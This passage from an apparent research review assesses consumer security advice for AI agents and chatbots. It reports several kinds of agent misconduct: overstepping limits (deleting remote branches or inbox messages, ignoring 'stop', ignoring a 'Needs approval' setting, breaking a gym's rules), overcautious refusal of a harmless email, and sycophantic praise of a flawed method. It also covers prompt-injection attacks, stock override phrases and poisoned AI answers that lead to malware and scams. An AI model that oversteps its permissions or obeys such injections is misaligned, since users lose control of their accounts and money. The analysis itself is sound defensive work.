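Attacks on the vaguest requests succeeded about twice as often as attacks on the most precise ones. But the study used different tasks for each of the three levels of precision, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The model mattered more than the request. The same injection succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, which left little room for better wording to help.

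Another test found a much smaller effect. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. With more specific instructions, the attack success rate fell from 50.0% to 44.0% for one model and from 42.9% to 36.0% for another. The groups of tasks were small enough that these differences could be due to chance.

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), telling agents where on a site to look generally made injections less successful. The exception was the "About" section, where it raised the success rate from 52% to 59%, so a precise instruction can also lead an agent to the hostile text.

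Narrow instructions also help when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code), and it issued a command to delete those on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Another wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

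Andrew's second request had a similar weakness. He asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list, and the agent treated the question as an order. He might have avoided the problem by writing "tell me how the waiting list works, but don't change anything". His first request was fairly specific, though, and the agent still broke the gym's rules to fulfil it. Even users who say exactly what they want may not foresee every shortcut they should forbid.

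Instructions in the chat also don't bind the agent the way a setting can. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told her agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's NCSC advises organisations not to rely on prompting alone. One reason is that the software may condense earlier text to make room during a long task, and can lose an important restriction.

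The advice to give narrow instructions is well supported as a habit that takes a few seconds, prevents some mistakes and probably makes attacks somewhat less likely to succeed. More than a third of the attacks in the tests by Seip and colleagues still succeeded when the instructions were specific. The advice is hardest to follow when users don't know in advance what needs doing, as with overnight email. They can first ask the agent for a list of messages that need a reply, and then choose which ones it should answer.

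### Trusted sites

Anthropic advises users of Claude in Chrome to begin with sites they trust. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, similarly recommended that agents with access to the user's logins stick to well-defined actions on "very trusted sites" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*).

Some evidence supports avoiding unfamiliar sites. Khodayari and colleagues searched for prompt injections and found that website operators themselves had written 78% of them. A user who avoids unfamiliar sites will avoid many of those operators. But a trustworthy operator may publish text from millions of strangers. Seip and colleagues captured pages from several well-known sites and assessed whether anyone other than the operator could change the content of each visible element.

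| Site | Elements that outsiders can change | Pages captured |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 50% | Software projects, issues, search |
| Stack Overflow | 42% | Questions, tag lists, a user profile |
| English Wikipedia | 37% | Article, discussion and history pages |
| Amazon | 30% | Search results, products |
| Booking.com | 27% | Home page, search results, hotels |
| New York Times | 5% | Section front pages |
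| Python documentation | 0% | Documentation |

These percentages come from 2 to 16 captures per site, and they count elements rather than words. About three quarters of the outsiders' elements in the whole dataset were long enough to hold an instruction. The rest, such as dates and prices, were too short.

The researchers also planted hostile text in their own copies of popular services. On the copies of Reddit and the workplace chat service Rocket.Chat, it misled unprotected agents in 13% to 38% of tasks. One of the hostile Reddit posts directed the agent to the wrong software project. Attacks succeeded most often on OwnCloud, a file-storage service, where text in a shared PDF worked in 76% of tasks with one model and 67% with the other. In a different set of tests, no attack through Reddit succeeded.

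Khodayari and colleagues found roughly 200 injections in comments and other visitor posts on real sites. But there seems to be no public case of a consumer losing money because an agent obeyed a comment on a major site.

"Use trusted sites" is incomplete advice. It reduces exposure to hostile operators, but readers could easily conclude that Amazon or Reddit is safe because they know the name. Telling people to consider who wrote the page would be more useful. An airline's own fare page or a software maker's documentation is a better place to send an agent with access to personal accounts than a page of reviews, listings or comments.

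### Logged-out browsing

An agent working in a browser where the user is signed in to a shop can usually see the user's order history and saved addresses, and may be able to buy things. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent starts without the user's logins, so it sees what a stranger would see. A hijacked agent then can't read the user's private messages, post under their name, change their settings or pay with a card saved on a shopping site.

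The attacker can still influence the agent's recommendations and may be able to get anything the user included in the request, such as travel dates or a home address.

Logged-out browsing works for tasks like comparing hotels, checking opening hours and reading product manuals. It rules out answering email, reordering groceries, changing an existing booking and reading subscriber-only pages. Andrew would probably have had to sign in to book his classes.

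Willison calls logged-out mode "very smart" and routinely uses a similar setup with his own coding agents. He is much more worried about agents that can use a person's logins, partly because he thinks it's unfair to leave the security decisions to the user.

In some products, staying logged out may be the main limit users can set. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail there without the approval ChatGPT required elsewhere. OpenAI says agent mode asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as purchases, but the software determines which steps are sensitive.

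The advice to browse logged out is well supported when an agent is researching products, because it keeps the agent out of the user's accounts and causes almost no inconvenience. To buy something, the user can complete the purchase personally or sign in to only that shop. Starting a new session before signing in is safer, because hostile text from the research may still be in the model's input.

### Watching the agent work

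Google's advice puts monitoring the agent first. OpenAI recommends monitoring it on sensitive sites and compares this to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. In Watch Mode, ChatGPT warns users when its agent reaches a sensitive site, such as a bank's, and pauses the agent if they leave that tab.

Willison tried Watch Mode in Atlas in October 2025, soon after the browser's launch. It didn't start on GitHub or on an online banking site, and the agent kept going after he switched to another application. OpenAI may have improved it since, but users should check that it has started before relying on it.

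Even an attentive user will miss most injections, since 87% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were hidden. Browsers don't display every part of a page's code, but an agent may receive the hidden parts if it reads the code or the text description that browsers prepare for screen readers.

The user can see the agent's behaviour, such as a visit to an unexpected site. Noticing this may give them time to stop a purchase, which usually takes several steps, but a data leak may need only a single web request. Some agents also give the user little to watch. Andrew's agent sent commands directly to the booking system, and Muse and Dots keep working after the user closes the app.

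Watching also takes time. A user who spends ten minutes watching an agent compare hotels saves some effort but no time. Experienced users seem to work differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let Anthropic's coding agent run for long periods, over 40 minutes in the longest sessions, but interrupt more often during complex tasks. Software practitioners often rely on logs and lists of changes to find out what an agent did, according to the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Consumers can similarly look through an agent's activity history after a task.

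Good evidence supports watching an agent for a few minutes on a bank's site or at a checkout, where a visible mistake could be expensive. Watching is incomplete as a general defence against hidden instructions, and Google's decision to rank it first is hard to justify.

#### "Red flag" phrases

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises employers to teach staff to recognize phrases such as "ignore instructions", "enter debug mode" and "share all data you can access". These phrases occur in real attacks, and anyone who sees one on a page should stop the agent. But people can't spot phrases in text that the browser doesn't display, and attackers can use other wording.

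Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a program that looks for injected text. It blocked all the standard attacks, but when the researchers adapted the attacks, 28.0% succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. Some of the successful text looked like ordinary data rather than an instruction. In one test by Seip and colleagues, the attack was just a download link with one wrong letter in the author's username. A person skimming the page for suspicious phrases would find nothing wrong.

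Stock injection phrases can also cause false alarms. ChatGPT refused when Michael and Roesner asked it to send an otherwise harmless email that contained one.

The advice helps people catch crude, visible attacks, but it is incomplete because it could lead them to trust a page with no obvious warning signs. Unexpected behaviour by the agent is a better signal, since it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording.

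### Approving actions

An approval request lets the user stop an action before it happens, whether the action results from an attack or a mistake. But people who receive many similar requests start approving them by reflex, an effect called habituation.

Researchers knew long before AI agents existed that people can accept security prompts without checking them. Seip and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Furnell and Thomson on people who do this when they face repeated prompts. Michael and Roesner cite later research on "privacy fatigue", which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

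#### How often people approve

The most detailed figures for agents come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its requests, up from 93% in an earlier article. Most of these requests are probably for harmless actions, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may be more willing to think about a plan than about the latest of many small requests, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

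Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous requests. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 requests.

Habituation could explain the decline, but not why most testers missed the danger even at the start. The approval requests may also have been hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear.

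These results may not apply directly to consumers. Anthropic's testers weren't risking their own files, and "pay $400 to this hotel" is easier to judge than a line of code. Anthropic also used the study to promote auto mode, its automated replacement for most approvals, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Auto mode became the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans in late October 2026. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

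#### Approving everything or only some actions

In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

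| | Every action | Rules by category |
|---|---|---|
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting the rules | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 67% |

The rules reduced the number of requests but also let more excessive actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Their approval rate may have been higher than that of people who reviewed every action partly because cautious participants chose "never" and so didn't see those requests. This can't explain the whole difference, because 31 of the 35 people who set rules saw the request to buy the lounge pass, and 61% of those 31 approved it, compared with 32% of people who reviewed every action.

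The study was a short simulation without real money or data, and 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended. Participants in a third group, where an automated reviewer controlled when approval was requested, each received ten requests and blocked 54% of the excessive actions. Still, the results give reason to doubt that people who receive fewer requests will read each one more carefully.

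The case for approving only some actions therefore depends mainly on cost, which was far lower for payments alone in the earlier break-even example. That example assumed that approvals prevent half of losses, but Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approvals prevent only that share of losses, the yearly chance of a $1,000 loss must be about 6%, rather than 1.7%, for approving payments to be worth the cost.

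Advice to approve every action is overcautious for most consumers. One-time approval is well supported for payments, messages to other people and deletions, where a few seconds of checking may prevent something irreversible. The Isle of Man's list also includes changes to permissions, which is sensible because an agent could expose a folder by sharing it, without sending a message or deleting anything. Approving only these actions leaves a gap, since an agent can leak data just by opening a web page. Limiting the agent's access and browsing logged out protect against that better than more approval requests would.

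A firm block works better than a request for actions the user never wants. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. A real product would first have to recognize the type of action. When Yan tested a model that sorted agents' tools into categories, a "never" rule based on its labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

Settings may also restrict an agent less than their names suggest. Michael and Roesner set Claude to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, its explanation was that it had inferred permission from their request. Users can test a setting on something harmless, such as a message to themselves.

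When an approval request appears, OpenAI advises users to check the action and the information the agent is about to share. For a payment, that means checking the recipient and the amount. A request can misdescribe the action, so for a large payment it is worth opening the order or invoice as well. Refusing a request may not stop the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach. Someone who objects to the result, and not just to the method, should stop the task.

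## Acting on what an assistant says

The usual advice is to check an AI assistant's answers before acting on them. In one of the more detailed versions, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man tells people to verify key facts with trusted sources, such as official websites or their bank, before they "click, download, pay, or run commands". How useful this advice is for security depends on whether it would have stopped the malware and scams that people have already reached through AI answers.

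### Malware

In December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated a Mac infected with an infostealer. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* explains that the owner had searched Google for how to clear disk space. A link near the top of the results led to a ChatGPT conversation whose step-by-step instructions included a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands. The owner ran it, and the malware then asked for the Mac's password and searched for saved logins, session tokens and cryptocurrency wallets.

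An attacker had created the conversation on the real ChatGPT website and made it public. Huntress found similar conversations on Grok, and variations of the search brought up the same kind of result. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) reports that the attackers used Google ads to bring people there. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) describes repeating the search and finding a malicious ChatGPT conversation at the top of the sponsored results. Kroll's *New AMOS Infection Vector Highlights Risks Around AI Adoption* reports that investigators used another infected Mac's browsing history to trace the infection to a ChatGPT page.

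A general reminder to check with a trusted source might not have helped these people, because they probably thought ChatGPT was one. They read in the conversation that the command was safe, and most readers couldn't have seen that it downloaded something, because part of it was encoded. The Mac gave no warning because its built-in check on downloaded apps doesn't inspect typed commands. Looking for Apple's own instructions would probably have worked, because a Mac's settings include a storage screen for this job.

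In that case, the attacker wrote the instructions, but two months later an AI answer itself recommended malware. Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* describes a user who searched Bing for a Windows version of OpenClaw and got an AI suggestion that linked to a fake installer on GitHub. The user downloaded and ran it, which put infostealers on the computer along with a program that let the attackers route traffic through it, so that a login with a stolen password would seem to come from the victim.

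The installer's presence on GitHub would have reassured many people. Even checking the published code might have reassured them, because the attackers had copied most of it from a legitimate project unrelated to the program they offered for download. People could have avoided the fake by starting from OpenClaw's own website, just as they can avoid the fake AI apps found through search ads by starting from the official site.

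### False phone numbers

The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number because he needed a shuttle to his cruise ship. He called the number in the AI Overview, the AI-written answer above the ordinary results. The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and its pickup points in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. Two bogus charges appeared the next day. He cancelled the card, and the charges were reversed.

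Scammers post fake help line numbers for companies on review sites and message boards. If enough pages repeat a number, a search engine or chatbot may present it as fact. The AI system only has to repeat a false statement, so the scammer doesn't need to give it hidden instructions.

Rivlin had first looked for a number in a trusted source, Royal Caribbean's app, and didn't find one, though the company says its apps, websites and invoices all show it. Asking a second AI system could have made things worse, because the reporter found both Google and ChatGPT giving the same false number for other cruise lines. Searching Google again would also have been a weak check, since scammers were planting false numbers in its ordinary results long before AI Overviews existed.

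Google said it had acted on several of the examples and was working on broader improvements, but the problem continued. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search were sending people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, Couch-Friedman's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reported that travellers were losing thousands of dollars. Neither article gives a rate, so the chance that any one phone number is false remains unknown.

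### Fraudulent shops

Fake shops are the only case with anything close to a measured rate. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

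ChatGPT included warnings with 24% of its risky results, a higher share than the others. About 6% of its answers still contained a risky site and no warning. If a minute of checking costs 33 cents (at $20 an hour) and the shopper would otherwise lose $50, checking pays when the chance of a loss is above 0.67%. The chance is that high if more than about one in nine of those unwarned answers leads to a purchase from the risky site. The estimate applies best to small brands and regional websites, where Podqi found the most trouble. Someone who already knows the shop gains little from checking.

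People have lost money this way. In *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, Caswell (2026) says she was scammed while shopping for a bathing suit, and offers seven warning signs. The scam-checking service Ask Silver also found ChatGPT recommending fake copies of defunct brands' websites, designed to steal bank details. A defunct brand has no official website to check, so the shopper needs to find out whether the company still trades.

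The four cases differ in which check would have worked:

| What the user found | A check that could easily have failed | A check that would probably have worked |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful command in a shared ChatGPT conversation | Confirming that the web address was ChatGPT's | Finding Apple's own instructions |
| A fake OpenClaw installer in Bing's AI answer | Confirming that it was on GitHub | Starting from OpenClaw's own website |
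| A false cruise-line number in Google's AI answer | Asking ChatGPT, or searching again | Using the number on an invoice |
| A risky shop in a chatbot's answer | Looking for the browser's padlock, which shows only that the connection is encrypted | Following a link from the brand's main website |

### Whether people notice bad advice

Some advisers hope that users will spot a bad answer if they think critically. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that they were trying out a new security chatbot. Each participant used it to set up a Windows laptop for working from home, completing one task each on passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, disk encryption and screen locks.

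The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice. Depending on the task, it recommended:

- a password of three or four characters
- opening firewall ports that should stay closed
- running several antivirus programs at once
- leaving the disk unencrypted
- turning off the screen lock, or setting the longest possible delay.

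Eight participants followed all the bad advice they received, and four followed some of it. Participants also reportedly used the bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 manipulated tasks. These counts don't quite match, since eight people with two tasks each and four with at least one would make at least 20 tasks. By either count, participants followed the bad advice on more than half of the manipulated tasks.

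Distrust didn't reliably protect people. The researchers classified participants as distrusting the chatbot in 17 of the manipulated tasks and trusting it in 11. One participant had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them anyway, having never configured a firewall. Another opened the ports the chatbot suggested, then said that a chatbot shouldn't be trusted to help an average person secure a computer.

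People's prior knowledge made more difference. Five of the six people whose trust the researchers could classify distrusted the bad screen-lock advice, because they could picture someone walking up to an unlocked laptop. Only two of six distrusted the antivirus advice, since two layers of protection sound better than one. Some participants also seemed to judge the advice by whether the directions matched the screen. One person's trust rose after the chatbot correctly showed where to find the screen-lock setting, even though it had recommended turning the lock off.

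The study was small, and the participants knew someone was observing them. They were playing employees whose company had told them to use this chatbot, which may have made them more obedient than people at home. Most importantly, they had no internet access, so they couldn't check the advice elsewhere. The experiment shows that people often fail to notice bad advice or to act on their doubts, but not how much a second source would have helped.

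### Chatbots as security advisers

Most chatbots aren't sabotaged, and many people ask them how to stay safe. Those people may use the chatbot to check all their other sources.

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested how good this advice is. The researchers took 450 questions about privacy, safety and security from Reddit posts written between 2021 and 2024, and reworded them as questions to a chatbot. The set had 50 questions on each of nine topics, such as hacked accounts, scams and harassment. Each of 18 models answered every question five times, giving 2,250 responses per model.

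Experts wrote a scoring guide for each question, with points for including important facts and avoiding errors, plus some for clarity and tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the guides to score all 40,500 responses. Its scores agreed closely with the experts' on facts (a correlation of 0.96) and less closely on style (0.78).

The average score was 82%. The best model in each family scored as follows:

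| Family | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT 5.0 | 87% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 84% |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% |
| Qwen | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 83% |
| Grok | Grok 4 | 83% |
| GLM | GLM 5.1 | 82% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek 3.2 | 80% |

The models did best on scams, at 88%. Their weakest topics were moderation tools, such as how to report or remove a post (77%), and privacy tools, such as VPNs and encryption (79%).

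Responses earn points for errors they avoid, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the advice was right. For example, even a blank response to the researchers' sample question about securely deleting files would have earned 18 of 43 points, or 42%. The share of poor responses is more informative. Across all models, 14% of responses scored below 65%, with the share ranging from about 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for the older Qwen 3. Some of these poor responses were dangerous. When asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical steps without mentioning that an abusive partner who notices the removal may become violent.

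A second chatbot often won't catch such errors. For 7% of the questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%. In the file-deletion question, the user described a method that left recoverable copies, and models tended to praise it instead of pointing out the flaw.

Seven of the eight researchers work at Google, and Google's models helped to write the scoring guides and graded the responses. An OpenAI model came first, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. All the models are now at least a generation old, but newer versions may not be much better at this. The researchers found that within most model families, scores had hardly changed from one version to the next, and some had fallen.

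In an earlier study, *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024), experts graded 900 GPT answers to common security questions. They rated 73% as fully accurate and 68% as thorough. How-to questions were a weak point, with errors in 31% of answers, often because the model described menus that didn't exist. GPT also gave the outdated tip to change passwords regularly and recommended VPNs as protection against phishing. Six answers included email addresses, none of which worked. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so their results don't show how much chatbots have improved.

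Neither study included a category on AI agents, and most of the Reddit posts behind HelpBench predate consumer agents. Nobody seems to have measured how well a chatbot answers a question such as "Is it safe to let Muse read my email?" There is some reason to expect worse answers, because nearly every practical question about an agent concerns a specific product, and its settings may have changed since the model was trained. In the 2024 study, 44% of GPT's answers about a specific product or company were fully accurate, thorough and relevant, compared with 60% of its other answers.

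### A version of "verify" that people can follow

The advice to "check what AI tells you" is sound but incomplete. It leaves out what counts as a check, and several natural choices would have failed. Advice to think critically is weaker still, because it relies on knowledge that many users don't have. Lit and colleagues' participants often had doubts but no instructions for acting on them.

More specific rules match the documented cases better:

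- *Never run a command you can't explain.* The explanation has to come from somewhere other than the page that supplied the command, because attackers write reassuring ones. The Isle of Man's version, to have a knowledgeable person review it, is just as good for anyone who knows such a person.
- *Take phone numbers from a bill, a bank card or the company's own website.* An AI answer can still help by explaining where on the bill to look.
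- *Don't pay an unfamiliar shop through a link in an AI answer.* Go to the brand's main website and look for its list of shops. A credit card also helps if this fails, as Rivlin's reversed charges show.
- *Before turning off or weakening a protection, read the maker's instructions.* This would have covered four of the five kinds of bad advice in the deception experiment. The exception is installing extra antivirus programs.

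The rule against running commands is well supported for ordinary users. It blocks a documented route to malware, and most people lose little by following it because they rarely need to type a command. Huntress's wording, never to run commands "from unfamiliar sources, even if they appear to come from trusted sources", is harder to apply because ChatGPT is a familiar source to the people the advice is meant to protect.

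The rules on phone numbers and shops are also well supported when money or card details are involved. Following them takes about a minute, and users can skip them for the many questions where a wrong answer would do no harm. They can still fail when the official source is hard to find, as Rivlin discovered. It is then safer to wait, or to contact the company through an existing booking or account, than to call a number from an AI answer.

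## How security advice affects adoption and risk

Even a good rule about phone numbers or shops protects only the people who hear it, remember it and act on it. Researchers have hardly studied how often people do this with AI security advice. Surveys record what people say they do with AI and why some avoid it, and a few experiments test warnings. Nobody appears to have given people different security advice and then compared how much access they granted an AI agent and how often attackers succeeded.

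### What people do with chatbots

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveys risky chatbot habits in detail, using answers from June and July 2024, long before Muse or Dots. The researchers screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and about 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. After excluding people who rushed or failed a quality check, the researchers had 906 weekly users.

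They asked what these users gave the chatbot, whether the users had created that material themselves, which other programs the chatbot could access, and whether the users redacted sensitive information, for example by changing names.

| What weekly users reported | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot text, images or documents they hadn't created | 39.3% | 34.9% |
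| Gave it access to another program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Did both | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Entered no sensitive information | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| Always redacted it | 22.3% | 13.0% |
| Never redacted it | 18.8% | 25.8% |

People who did both took the greatest risk, because they gave an attacker a possible source (a way to influence the AI) and a sink (a capability the attacker could misuse). In their leisure time, people most often connected AI to a calendar (6.7%) or email (5.8%). The figures for 2026 are probably much higher.

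Most people were careful with the most obviously dangerous details but knew much less about the settings. More than 92% of those who used chatbots at work said they never entered bank account details, passwords or passport numbers into them. Of all 906 users, 54% didn't know that providers could use their data to improve a model. Only 14% knew that they could opt out, and another 77% weren't sure whether they could.

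These are self-reports, and the true amount of sharing may be higher. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not think of that as sharing sensitive information.

The survey had no question about what advice people had heard, but it gives some indication of whether worry changes behaviour. Concern about privacy and security did not predict whether people uploaded other people's material or connected a program. For connecting programs at work, the only significant predictor was whether the employer allowed chatbots. Concern did help to predict frequent redaction at work. Worried people may therefore take the precaution they know about and skip the others, though a survey at one point in time can't establish that.

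### Trust in agents and reasons for avoiding AI

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 51% said they never used chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, report the reasons that non-users called major:

- 60% weren't interested
- 54% worried about how their personal information would be used
- 45% didn't trust chatbots to be accurate
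- 29% didn't know how to use them.

About 28% of all US adults don't use chatbots and have a major concern about personal information. But people could choose several reasons for not using them, and many of those who worried about privacy may have had no interest in chatbots anyway.

Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults in Britain between 12 and 15 June 2026 for King's College London and Responsible AI UK (RAi UK, 2026). King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% deliberately limited their use. The most common reason, at 29%, was concern about "data privacy, security and compliance". The word "compliance" suggests that some respondents were thinking of rules at work.

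Surveys about agents come mostly from companies with products to sell. SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, surveyed 2,026 US adults. In November, Bacudo (2026) reported in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* that half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details for a purchase they had requested. The share ranged from 34% of Millennials to 65% of Boomers. SEON also found that 68% used an agent at least weekly for a personal task, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding, nine months earlier, that only 49% of adults used chatbots at all. SEON's respondents may have counted ordinary chatbots as agents, or they may have been keener on technology than the general public.

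A YouGov survey from December 2025 found even more caution in Britain, where 72% said they would never trust AI to act for them without approval of each action. Only 14% had any trust in AI to make decisions or take actions. (YouGov's list of key findings says 18%, but the detailed answers add up to 14%.)

People's survey answers may differ from what they do with a working agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which everyday tasks people would hand over, acknowledges that its participants judged hypothetical situations and might change their minds after experiencing real errors or benefits.

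### The closest experiment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, randomly gave people different warnings and then exposed them to simulated attacks. Their 303 participants worked with agents on tasks such as answering email, planning a trip and choosing a job candidate. In every task, the researchers had sabotaged the agent's work, for instance by hiding instructions in a CV. Each participant did three of nine tasks and received one of three warnings:

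- a notice shown once, at the start
- an icon and a short warning next to every response
- an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced suspicious output, and that the participant had to acknowledge.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those shown the one-time notice, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0% for the constant reminder and 25.0% for the alerts. Fewer could describe what had gone wrong, from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alerts.

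The paper gives two sets of group sizes, roughly 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. By either count, the gap between the notice and the alerts is unlikely to be due to chance. It varied a great deal by task, however:

| Task | Noticed something with the one-time notice | Noticed something with the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
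| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues think the alerts helped most where checking was easy. Participants could quickly see that a cover letter was odd, but needed more effort to check a travel price or discover that an email agent had leaked something. Only about 20 to 33 people did each task with the alerts, so the rate for each task is imprecise. Still, email and travel are among the main tasks consumers want agents for, and in those tasks most people didn't notice the attack even when an alert interrupted them at the right moment.

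Everyone in the experiment received some warning, so it can't show whether the one-time notice was better than nothing. The alerts also depend on the software recognizing suspicious output, and a product that could do so reliably could block the action instead.

### Does frightening advice keep people from useful tools?

The surveys are consistent with this idea but don't demonstrate it. They show that many people avoid or limit their use of AI because of privacy concerns, but not that security advice caused those concerns or that these people would have benefited from using AI more. The concerns could also have come from reading about a data breach or from distrust of AI companies.

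The best experimental evidence is indirect, because it comes from labels about sycophancy rather than security. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that agreed with its users too readily. A label that only disclosed the use of AI had no clear effect on how people saw the chatbot. Labels that explained the sycophancy reduced people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. A reduction of 0.15 means that, about 54% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would be less inclined to return than a randomly chosen person who didn't. If the label had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

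The labels had a small deterrent effect and hardly reduced the influence of the chatbot's advice. If security warnings worked the same way, they would deter a few people and give the rest little protection.

Other warnings have done better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) showed a randomly chosen group of participants a short general warning before they talked with a chatbot that tried to change their views, and the warning gave some protection. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings inside a chat. Participants became more critical of individual answers, while their overall trust in chatbots stayed largely the same. When asked about chats without the nudges, 27 of 45 described being more careful or less trusting. These results suggest that advice can make people more careful without driving them away from chatbots, at least in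 the short term.

Alarming news about AI agents hasn't obviously stopped their spread. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that downloads of Muse have soared since its launch. But downloads might have risen even faster without the bad publicity, so we can't tell from the trend how many people the news deterred.

### Do people ignore long lists?

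No experiment seems to have compared a long list of AI security tips with a short one. Consumers could easily be given more tips than they will follow, because AsiaOne's summary of Singapore's five steps for using agents contains more than 20 recommendations. At two minutes each, setup would take about 40 minutes, and several recommendations, such as monitoring the agent and checking its activity history, require continuing effort.

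The closest evidence is about general security advice. Redmiles and her colleagues found that users' priorities barely matched the experts', so people who choose a few items from a long list may skip the most important ones. Herley's argument about the effort that advice demands also suggests this.

Even short warnings often go unread. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, only 24% of the participants who received the one-time notice noticed it. Some guides may be failing because nobody sees them, and cutting those from 20 tips to five would achieve little. Showing a single tip when it applies, such as a reminder about password resets when someone connects a mailbox, may matter more.

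The claim that long lists make people ignore everything on them is plausible but is still conjecture. Advisers have good reason to put the most valuable tip first, though, because some readers won't reach the end.

### Does reassurance lead people to grant more access?

An experiment by Li and colleagues found some direct evidence that visible protections increase trust. People who missed an attack often said they trusted agents more afterwards, especially if they had seen the constant reminders or the alerts. One said that an alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

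Some of that trust may have come from finishing a task that seemed to go well. The researchers measured trust, but not whether people connected more accounts or chose looser permissions.

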